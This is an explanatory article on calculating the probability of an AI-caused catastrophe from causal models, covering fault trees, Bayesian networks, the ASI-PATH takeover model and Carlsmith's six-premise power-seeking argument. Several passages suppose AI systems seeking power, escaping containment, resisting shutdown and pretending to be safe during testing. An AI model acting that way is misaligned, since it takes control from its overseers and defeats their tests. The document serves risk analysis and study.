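# Estimating the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe from a causal model

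## What it means to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from its parts

The probability of an AI-caused catastrophe is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause harm above a given threshold (such as a number of deaths, a sum of money, or a degree of lost human control) within a given period. The most severe catastrophes are existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An analyst can estimate the probability as a single overall judgement, or calculate it by splitting the catastrophe into the events that would lead to it, putting a probability on each, and combining the probabilities. Nuclear engineers have calculated the risk of reactor accidents this way since the 1970s, and researchers are now trying to do the same for AI.

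Direct estimates, often called "p(doom)", are more familiar, and they vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, so these figures are not all for the same outcome. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

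People's estimates can differ widely even when they answer the same question. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that progress in AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median answer was 5 percent, their mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk also asked 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10 percent. The models' agreement adds little evidence, because they are probably repeating published polls and other human writing.

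Part of the trouble is that the survey question has no deadline. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure and set a deadline. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a deadline when he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". But a reader who doubts that figure cannot tell from it which steps toward extinction Hubinger thinks are likely.

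*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds about the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030, defined as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale. On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe if no new safeguards were added. The researchers note that the experts may have pictured different causal routes to the same threshold. Two people who both answer 20 percent may therefore disagree about nearly all the events that would lead to a catastrophe.

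### Frequency, credence and two kinds of uncertainty

In this field, "probability" can mean two different things. A frequency is the average number of times an event happens per unit of time. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a power plant that loses its outside electricity supply 0.05 times a year. The losses are 20 years apart on average, but they don't happen at regular intervals. If they happen at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT). For this plant, the probability over ten years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent.

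An estimate of a 10 percent chance of AI-caused extinction is a credence, a probability that expresses a person's degree of belief, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Credences follow the same arithmetic as frequencies, so one calculation can use both. For example, it can combine a counted rate of how often criminals attack power companies with an expert's credence that a new AI system would help them succeed.

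A calculated probability of catastrophe does not predict whether one will happen. Siu and colleagues compare a risk model to the odds on two fair dice, where 7 is the most likely total but has only a 6 in 36 chance of coming up. A gambler who knows these odds still can't predict the next roll. Similarly, a year without a catastrophe would not refute an estimate of 5 percent.

Analysts also distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. If a pump sometimes fails to start, the number of failures in the next hundred attempts depends partly on chance, and that part of the uncertainty is aleatory. The pump's underlying failure rate is fixed, but the engineer does not know it exactly. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more trials would reduce it. Siu and colleagues stress that the division is a modelling decision rather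 than a fact of nature, so analysts have to say what they treat as random.

With advanced AI, most of the uncertainty is epistemic. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the short historical record, outside researchers' lack of access to the systems, and the way developers make them. Training fits billions of numbers to data, and there is no blueprint that shows how the resulting system will behave. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's credence and revise it as evidence comes in.

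### The rules for combining probabilities

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. The chain rule uses it to find the probability that both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For a longer chain, each new factor is conditional on everything before it. Touzet and colleagues quote a three-step version for AI from the risk researcher Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues:

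P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

With invented values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the scenario has a probability of 0.01, or 1 percent.

The chain rule holds however strongly the events influence one another. Because it always holds, it gives no information about the world until someone supplies the numbers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which uses the rule to break down catastrophe probabilities, calls the result "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate". Analysts make mistakes when they multiply unconditional probabilities where the rule requires conditional ones. That shortcut is valid only if the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other.

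Often any one of several causes would be enough. If two independent causes have probabilities p and q, the chance that neither occurs is (1 − p)(1 − q), so the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), whether or not A and B are independent. Subtracting P(A and B) avoids double-counting the cases in which both occur.

Engineers diagram these combinations in a fault tree, which starts from an undesired "top event" and traces it back to its root causes, as defined in the glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. An event tree instead works forward from a first event through the events that could follow.

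Here is a small fault tree with invented numbers. The top event is that, within a year, an AI-aided cyber attack on a country's power grid causes more than $1 billion in damage. An AND gate under it joins two conditions: someone launches a serious attack, and the defences fail. The attack can come from criminals (probability 0.10) or from a hostile state (0.05), so an OR gate sits below the first condition. If the two are independent,

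P(attack) = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145

Suppose the defences fail in 20 percent of serious attacks. Then P(top event) = 0.145 × 0.20 = 0.029, or 2.9 percent.

The 20 percent figure is also open to question, and the analyst can break it down in the same way as the top event. Suppose the defences fail only if intruders break into the control system (0.40) and the backup controls then fail (0.50 given a break-in). The probability that the defences fail is then 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The break-in could in turn happen because the attackers find a flaw in the software or trick an employee into handing over a password. This process is called recursion. The analyst keeps splitting events into their causes until they reach quantities that someone can estimate directly, which are the inputs. The analyst then works back up the tree, calculating the probability at one gate at a time.

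Wrong assumptions about independence cause larger errors at an AND gate than at an OR gate. If criminals and states never attacked in the same year, the chance of an attack would be 0.15, and if states attacked only in years when criminals did, it would be 0.10. Either way, the probability of the top event would stay between 2 and 3 percent. Suppose instead that backup controls fail 50 percent of the time after a break-in, because intruders can disable them, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. Their overall failure rate is 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.26. An analyst who multiplied by that rate instead of 0.50 would get 1.5 percent for the top event, about half the correct answer, and the error can be larger in longer chains.

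The example also uses exact values for its inputs, as if they were known. Suppose the chance of a criminal attack could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20, that of a state attack from 0.02 to 0.10, and that of failed defences from 0.05 to 0.50. The top event then has a probability of 0.3 percent if every input is at its lowest and 14 percent if every input is at its highest. Monte Carlo simulation shows how the results are distributed between these extremes. A computer draws a random value for each input, choosing likelier values more often, calculates the probability of the top event, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might be 0.08, 0.07 and 0.30, which gives 4.3 percent. If the inputs vary independently, results near 0.3 or 14 percent are rare, because all three inputs are seldom near their lowest or highest values at once.

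The result is a distribution, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* warns that such results "can't be reduced to a single number". The simulation also can't improve on its input ranges, and Touzet and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among its drawbacks.

### From reactor safety to AI

The method began in nuclear power. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed that analysts consider a wide range of possible accidents and the likelihood of each, instead of dividing accidents into "credible" and "incredible" ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied the idea in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, and the aerospace and chemical industries developed it further (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew fault trees for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence but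 did not assign probabilities to them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later assigned probabilities to a chain of six premises, and since 2025 several groups have built numerical models of AI-aided cyberattacks.

Regulators have started to ask for such work. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model and estimate systemic risks, and California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks. Both largely leave the method to the companies.

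### What splitting the estimate is meant to achieve

The clearest benefit is that other people can inspect the assumptions. Siu and colleagues call this openness, meaning that a reviewer can follow how the inputs produce the result, see whether the model includes a particular problem, and change an assumption to see how the result changes. Anyone who thinks the power-grid figure of 2.9 percent is too low has to say which part of the model is wrong, perhaps the 0.05 for hostile states or the omission of a kind of attacker from the tree.

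Estimating the parts separately also helps analysts find where they disagree. Suppose a second analyst puts the chance of an attack at 0.04 and the chance that the defences then fail at 0.75. The product is 3 percent, almost the same as before. If the two analysts gave only their overall estimates, they would seem to agree. But the first expects frequent attacks and fairly good defences, while the second expects rare attacks and poor defences, and they would want different evidence to settle the matter.

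A model can also rank causes. In the power-grid example, halving the chance of a break-in halves the probability of the top event, from 2.9 to 1.45 percent. Halving the chance of a state attack only lowers it to 2.45 percent. On these numbers, if both halvings cost the same, spending on better defences would do more good than spending on deterring states. Comparisons like this have surprised reactor analysts. Siu and colleagues describe a French study from around 1990 which found that core damage could, under some conditions, be about as frequent during shutdown and low-power operation as at full power. The NRC then commissioned its own analyses of two plants. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it reveals gaps in the evidence.

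Calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe from its parts depends on the parts being easier to estimate than the total, and they may not be. In nuclear power, whole plants differ too much in design and operation for one plant's accident record to be much use in assessing another, but Siu and colleagues note that components such as pumps are similar enough for engineers to pool their failure records. Engineers can therefore estimate the poorly known probability of a reactor accident from counts of component failures.

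Splitting an AI catastrophe into component events often produces events that nobody has counted either. Developers can test whether a capability exists, but it is much harder to find out how many people would misuse it and how often misuse would end in mass harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, tests of AI systems show what a system can do but not how likely or damaging its use would be, incident records often omit AI's role, and experts struggle to give informed judgements without initial data. The list of causes may also be incomplete. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can mostly identify in advance how a system might fail, and this assumption poorly suits AI systems that people use for almost anything. Leaving a cause out of an OR gate treats it as impossible, which makes the total probability too low.

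Someone who states a total probability outright is guessing at the same unknowns without writing them down. That is a good reason to show the steps, but showing them does not make the product accurate. If an analyst's estimates for three factors in a chain are each three times too high, the product is 27 times too high. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but an analyst who is too pessimistic or too optimistic about AI in general is likely to err in the same direction at every step.

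## Defining the event and drawing the causal model

An analyst has to define the top event before drawing its causes, because the definition determines which causes belong in the diagram. The definition needs a threshold of harm, a deadline and a statement of the conditions the analyst assumes.

### Stating the top event

Thresholds for a catastrophe differ widely. California's SB 53 covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to a workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues. The AI company xAI uses a threshold of over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and counts only harm from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The survey by Saeri and colleagues used 1 million deaths or $100 billion. A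 cyberterrorist attack on a power grid that cost $2 billion would meet the first two thresholds but not the survey's. Raising the threshold also removes causes from the diagram. For example, a faulty AI trading program might lose $1 billion, but it seems unlikely to kill a million people.

For the worst outcomes, the analyst also has to choose a kind of harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment as separate endpoints. These differ because a civilisation could collapse and later recover, and people could live for centuries under the control of machines.

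Barrett and Baum (2016) show in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* how much depends on the definition of the event. Their model, ASI-PATH, concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They leave "major global catastrophe" undefined, except that humanity's loss of control over its own future does not count as one by itself, a position they call contestable. Their model therefore requires a superintelligence to gain overwhelming power and then use it harmfully. If losing control counted as the catastrophe, the second half of the model would be unnecessary, and the probability could only rise or stay the same.

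The deadline matters just as much. A constant risk of 1 percent a year adds up to 9.6 percent over ten years and 39.5 percent over fifty. ASI-PATH has no deadline, so its condition that someone builds an AI able to improve itself could refer to this decade or to any time at all. Someone could reasonably think this is unlikely this decade but likely eventually.

The probability of catastrophe depends on background conditions, which are easy to forget. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if governments pass no new safety laws and 2 percent if they do, and thinks the laws have an even chance of passing. The overall probability is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 percent. All three figures are correct, because the first two each assume what governments will do and the third averages over both possibilities.

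The estimated increase in risk depends on the baseline the analyst chooses. Most AI companies' safety frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems rather than with what attackers can do without AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can make growing danger look acceptable. If each of five successive models raises the risk by one percentage point, comparing each model with the previous one shows a one-point increase every time, even though the fifth leaves the risk five points higher than it would be without AI.

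The same frameworks rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which two assessors could read differently. The AI company Magic has a more exact criterion, which is at least a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Because this criterion describes what an AI model can do, it could help an analyst estimate an input to a causal model of harm, but it cannot be the top event.

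### Chains and fault trees

The experts at the workshop had not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk, and Jackson and colleagues add that results from different kinds are hard to compare. The simplest kind is a single chain of steps, all of which must happen. Barrett and Baum first describe their scenario as such a chain. Humans create a "seed AI" that can improve itself. It produces increasingly intelligent AIs, a process called takeoff, which leads to superintelligence. The superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for world domination, and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

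A chain can't show separate routes to the same step. For example, people might build a seed AI by copying the human brain or by inventing a new design, but a chain must combine these routes or omit one. The fault tree in ASI-PATH, published in a journal in 2017, shows them separately.

ASI-PATH's top event occurs only if six conditions all hold. Three give the AI its power: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, someone builds a seed AI, and containment fails. The other three make it dangerous: human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting unsafely. Some of these conditions are split by further gates. For example, "seed AI is created" has an OR gate with three inputs: new designs, whole brain emulation and a catch-all for other types. Whole brain emulation in turn has an AND gate, because it requires scanning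 a brain, translating the scan into a digital representation and running the simulation.

Engineers use such a tree to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. A cut set in ASI-PATH would include one way to build the seed AI, one way for containment to fail, and one way for each of the other conditions to be met. Preventing any one event in a cut set stops that combination from causing the top event.

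Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable as it improves, openness to correction during takeoff, and a catch-all for anything else. They were unsure whether any one of these would be enough to make the AI safe or whether it would need all four. If one is enough, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail, which calls for an AND gate. An OR gate is right if the AI needs all four, because a single failure then makes it unsafe. They label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving a probability to each version.

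The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can affect the result more than the inputs do. If each of the four measures independently has a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is 6 percent with an AND gate and 94 percent with an OR gate. One gate in the paper is also accidentally ambiguous. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they write that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off "and" nobody contains it, which requires both failures.

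Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because they considered many of the inputs too uncertain to quantify without much more research. The two halves of the tree are also not independent, because both depend on takeoff speed. One way to make an AI's goals safe, training it during takeoff, works only if takeoff is slow enough for people to intervene. A slow takeoff also makes containment easier. A basic fault tree treats its lowest events as independent, so anyone adding probabilities would have to include takeoff speed as a shared cause in both halves.

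### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree suits questions about what happens after something has gone wrong. Suppose AI-aided intruders enter a power grid's control system. The damage depends on whether the operators detect them, whether the backup controls hold, and whether engineers restore power within a day. These three branch points give up to eight paths, each with its own probability and amount of damage. An event tree can therefore cover several levels of harm, whereas a fault tree has only one top event. But an event tree does not show why the intruders got in, and each new branch point can double the number of paths.

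A bow-tie diagram joins the fault tree and the event tree at a central event, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control. The fault tree, on the left, shows what could lead to the escape and includes the safeguards that prevent it. The event tree, on the right, shows what could follow and includes the safeguards that limit the harm. To get the probability of a catastrophe, the analyst multiplies the probability of the escape by the chance that it leads to harm above the threshold.

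The join also discards information about how the central event happened. A highly capable AI is more likely to escape and more likely to resist shutdown afterwards. If the right side uses one average chance of shutdown for all escapes, it will overstate the chance of shutting down the most capable systems.

### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

A Bayesian network can represent such a shared cause directly. Each variable is a node, and arrows lead to it from its "parents", the variables that directly influence it. A conditional probability table gives the chance of each of the node's states for every combination of its parents' states. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

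P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ given its parents) × … × P(Xₙ given its parents)

The power-grid example shows the difference this makes. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that attackers obtain a highly capable AI system this year. If they do, the chance of a serious attack is 0.4 and the chance that the defences then fail is 0.5. If they don't, both chances are 0.1. The probability of major damage is

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.067, or 6.7 percent

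Multiplying the average chance of an attack (0.19) by the average chance that defences fail (0.22) would give only 4.2 percent. Analysts can also update the network with new evidence. If they learn that the attackers have the AI system, the probability of major damage rises to 20 percent. If they instead learn that major damage has occurred, the probability that the attackers had the system is about 90 percent.

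Jackson and colleagues propose a network of this kind to judge when AI has made cyber threats intolerable. In their sample top event, AI models' knowledge, tool use and ease of access change attackers' methods so much that attackers outpace defences, or cause "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". They develop one part of the network, phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information or money. Candidate nodes include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well AI selects and profiles victims, how much of an attack it automates, and how many attacks occur. The node for the increase in the number of attacks has four states, and may depend on the availability of AI tools and the quality of phishing detection.

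They also collect evidence that could inform the tables. In one experiment, 54 percent of recipients clicked the link in automated phishing messages, about the same as for messages written by human experts and far above the 12 percent for traditional attacks. An industry group counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from 274,681 in the same quarter of 2020. The experiment is better evidence of AI's effect than the count, because attacks could have multiplied for other reasons. But a click is only one step towards serious damage, and it would need its own node in the network.

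The network is an illustration, with no calculated result. Jackson and colleagues admit that the sample threshold keeps some of the vagueness they criticise in companies' frameworks. The network's top event is a change in attackers' methods, so estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require adding nodes for the deaths or financial losses that follow.

One reason to use a Bayesian network here is that data are scarce. Jackson and colleagues write that Monte Carlo simulations typically need established historical datasets, while Bayesian networks can give meaningful results with little data. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because a simulation can draw values from ranges that experts supply, and a Bayesian network still needs a number in every cell of its probability tables.

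An influence diagram adds decisions to a Bayesian network. In ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum include decision nodes for review boards, safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining AI systems, and using some AIs to restrain others. An arrow from a decision to an event means that the choice changes the event's probability. The review boards have a separate arrow to each way of building a seed AI, because a board might easily stop a large dedicated project but have little power over an AI that emerged from the internet. With numbers attached, the diagram would show how much each policy lowers the risk.

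### Turning written arguments into networks

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much broader map of the main hypotheses and disagreements in the whole debate about catastrophic AI risk. The project team extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, using published arguments and advice from experts. The map starts with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, then covers possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, the speed of progress, whether training will produce systems that pursue goals of their own, and the effects of safety research.

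In one strand of the map, whether advanced AI will act as an agent affects whether it will redesign itself, which affects whether its abilities will grow very fast, which in turn affects the chance of a catastrophe. The final outcomes include a takeover by an AI with a decisive advantage and a gradual loss of control in which no AI seizes power. ASI-PATH covers only the takeover.

An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one node should change the estimate for another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, surveys of forecasters can inform an estimate of when advanced AI will arrive, but changing the survey answers would not change when it arrives. Such arrows are enough to calculate a probability, but to predict what a new policy would do, the analyst has to know which arrows are causal.

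The team also made an initial software version that accepts probability estimates. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Valentin Jakob Meyer's thesis, estimates that mapping arguments by hand took 200 to 400 hours of expert work for each formal model. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a system in which language models do this work in minutes. First, a language model turns a text into an outline of claims and their causes, in a format called ArgDown. The second stage adds probabilities, in a format called BayesDown, and software converts the result into a Bayesian network. People can check the structure between the two stages.

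Writing an argument in this form can expose mistakes. A sample BayesDown entry in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists a 20 percent probability that humanity loses control over its future. It lists the probability of an existential catastrophe as 95 percent if that happens and 0.1 percent if it does not. These figures imply an overall probability of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 19 percent, but the entry lists it as 5 percent.

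Meyer reports extracting Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI successfully, but describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary. The thesis's *Discussion* chapter gives an example of what the system might miss. If a sentence says that alignment is achievable but that economic incentives undermine it, the system could extract both claims without the link between them. As a check, two people built a network by hand from a paper on near-term AI (*Appendix N*). If the system's network matched a handmade one, that would show that the system had extracted the paper's argument correctly, though the paper could still be wrong about the risk.

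### A model with two branches

A small model can show which inputs a calculation needs. Let the top event be that AI causes more than 1 million deaths by the end of 2035, assuming governments do not halt AI development. "Causes" means that the deaths would not have happened without AI. The model has two branches, one for people misusing AI and one for AI systems escaping human control.

```
More than 1 million deaths caused by AI by the end of 2035
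└── OR
    ├── Misuse by people
    │     attempt → access to AI → success → mass deaths
    ├── Loss of control
    │     dangerous system → conflicting goals → deployment
    │     → failed containment → mass deaths
    └── Leak: any cause not listed above
```

The model needs ten inputs, leaving aside the leak for now. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps in its branch, and all the values are invented.

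| Branch | Input | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Number of serious attempts at mass killing by the deadline | 50 |
| Misuse | Share of attempts in which the attackers can use a capable AI system | 0.4 |
| Misuse | Chance that such an attempt succeeds with AI | 0.012 |
| Misuse | Chance that the same attempt would succeed without AI | 0.002 |
| Misuse | Chance that a successful attack kills more than 1 million people | 0.1 |
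| Loss of control | Chance that someone builds a system able to defeat human control | 0.5 |
| Loss of control | Chance that its goals conflict with its developers' intentions | 0.3 |
| Loss of control | Chance that they deploy it anyway, knowingly or not | 0.5 |
| Loss of control | Chance that people then fail to contain it | 0.5 |
| Loss of control | Chance that more than 1 million people die as a result | 0.8 |

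In the misuse branch, AI is available in 50 × 0.4 = 20 attempts. It raises the chance of success from 0.002 to 0.012, an uplift of 0.01. Multiplying the uplift by 0.1 gives each attempt a 0.001 chance of causing the top event, if AI never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one causes it is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent. The five loss-of-control inputs multiply to 3 percent. If the branches are also independent, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9 percent.

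The list of inputs depends on the top event. If the top event were permanent loss of human control, the last input would drop out and its branch would rise to 3.75 percent, while most of the misuse branch would become irrelevant. If it were extinction, much lower estimates would have to replace both estimates of mass deaths.

More capable AI would make both branches more likely, so they are not independent. As in the power-grid fault tree, dependence has little effect at the OR gate, where the total stays between 3 and 5 percent, but it matters more within a branch. A system capable enough to defeat human control might also be good at hiding its goals during testing, so the estimate for deployment has to allow for that.

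### Missing pathways, feedback loops and large tables

The two branches leave out many possible causes, such as a war that starts because AI systems give generals bad advice. A leak term is the probability that the top event happens through some cause that the model does not list. With a leak of L, the formula becomes

P(top event) = 1 − (1 − P(misuse)) × (1 − P(loss of control)) × (1 − L)

A leak of 1 percent raises the total from 4.9 to 5.9 percent, and a leak of 5 percent raises it to 9.7 percent, in which case the causes in the model account for only about half the total. Nobody can break the leak down without listing the missing causes, so an analyst can do little more than guess its size and show the result for several values. Barrett and Baum include catch-all nodes for unknown causes, such as "other seed AI", but these don't help estimate the probability of those causes either.

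Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that many current models give a lower bound on the risk because they leave out some scenarios. That is true only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. Models can also leave out safeguards. For example, an analyst who forgot that some AI systems might help restrain others would overestimate the chance that containment fails.

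A different problem arises when causes and effects form a loop. A serious cyberattack may lead companies to improve their defences, which reduces later attacks, and companies may then spend less on defence. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain this loop, because its arrows must never lead back to where they started. The usual solution is to give each variable a separate node for each period, so three variables tracked yearly for ten years need 30 nodes. Attacks in 2027 can then influence defences in 2028, which influence attacks in 2029.

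Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but warn that it adds many uncertain inputs. Analysts could instead keep a simple model and rebuild it often, or simulate attackers and defenders who react to one another. Workshop participants doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up with changing risks. Loops matter in estimates of catastrophe because a smaller disaster might prompt governments to act, and a model without that response could overstate the risk in later years.

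Conditional probability tables also grow very quickly. A node with n yes-or-no parents needs a probability for each of 2ⁿ combinations, which means 32 for five parents and 1,024 for ten. Extra states make the tables even larger. If the four-state node for phishing volume had five parents with three states each, its table would cover 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Each would need three probabilities (the fourth follows because they add up to 1), for a total of 729, which is more than any expert could estimate carefully.

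A noisy-OR gate reduces the number of probabilities to estimate by assuming that each cause has a fixed probability of producing the effect, independently of the other causes. The probability of the effect is then 1 minus the probability that all the causes present, and the leak (any cause left out of the model), fail to produce it. Ten causes need only 11 numbers, one for each cause and one for the leak. The gate is a poor fit when causes are dangerous only in combination, since instructions for making a weapon and a laboratory in which to make it may each be harmless alone.

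Another remedy is to add intermediate nodes. If five of the ten parents feed into a yes-or-no node for attackers' ability and the other five into one for the strength of defences, the three tables need 68 numbers (32 + 32 + 4) instead of 1,024. But each group of five can then affect the outcome only through a single yes-or-no summary, so the model cannot represent a particular skill that defeats one particular defence.

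## A chain of six premises and the different answers it has given

Joe Carlsmith's widely discussed report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) models one route to existential catastrophe as a single chain of six premises, with no branches. Carlsmith gave each premise a credence and multiplied the credences to get a probability of about 5 percent by 2070. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding how much priority to give to AI. Other people have since put their own numbers on the same premises, and their results range from almost zero to more than 77 percent.

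In Carlsmith's route to catastrophe, people build AI systems whose objectives differ from what they intended. The systems seek power, because power helps with almost any objective, and humans permanently lose control. He leaves out catastrophes caused by people misusing AI or by AI that does harm without seeking power, so his top event is narrower than "AI causes an existential catastrophe".

### The premises and their credences

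The chain concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and it understands what it would gain from power over people. Each credence in the table is conditional on the premises above it.

| Short name | Premise | Credence | Product so far |
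|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
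| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The figure for timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast, which he does not argue for in the report. On incentives, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, but he gave a 20 percent chance that collections of specialised systems would do the work instead.

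Carlsmith found alignment difficulty much harder to judge. Machine learning selects systems by how they behave in training and doesn't let developers set objectives directly, so he thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But the premise sets a lower standard: the system only has to behave safely in the situations it will actually meet. Training against visible power-seeking might achieve much of this, and tests would expose many failures before deployment. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour and was unsure how common it would be.

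A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave a 35 percent chance of avoiding failures on that scale, partly because he expected "warning shots", meaning smaller failures in weaker systems that alert people to the problem. He saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all human power, but he thought a world that had let things go that far would be in a dire position.

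Carlsmith asks readers to treat these numbers with caution. Low estimates for every premise gave him about 1 percent and high ones about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He was also generally suspicious of forecasts this specific, and he noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent. He did not publish new credences for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had revised. When he changed jobs in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he put the probability of AI destroying humanity's entire future in the "double-digit" percentages. That figure has no deadline and is not limited to the six premises, so it is not a direct update of his two earlier estimates.

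### What other people answered

Twelve invited reviewers gave their own credences. They were the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, the researchers and forecasters Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares, and two anonymous reviewers. In 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. All figures below are percentages.

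| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
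| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

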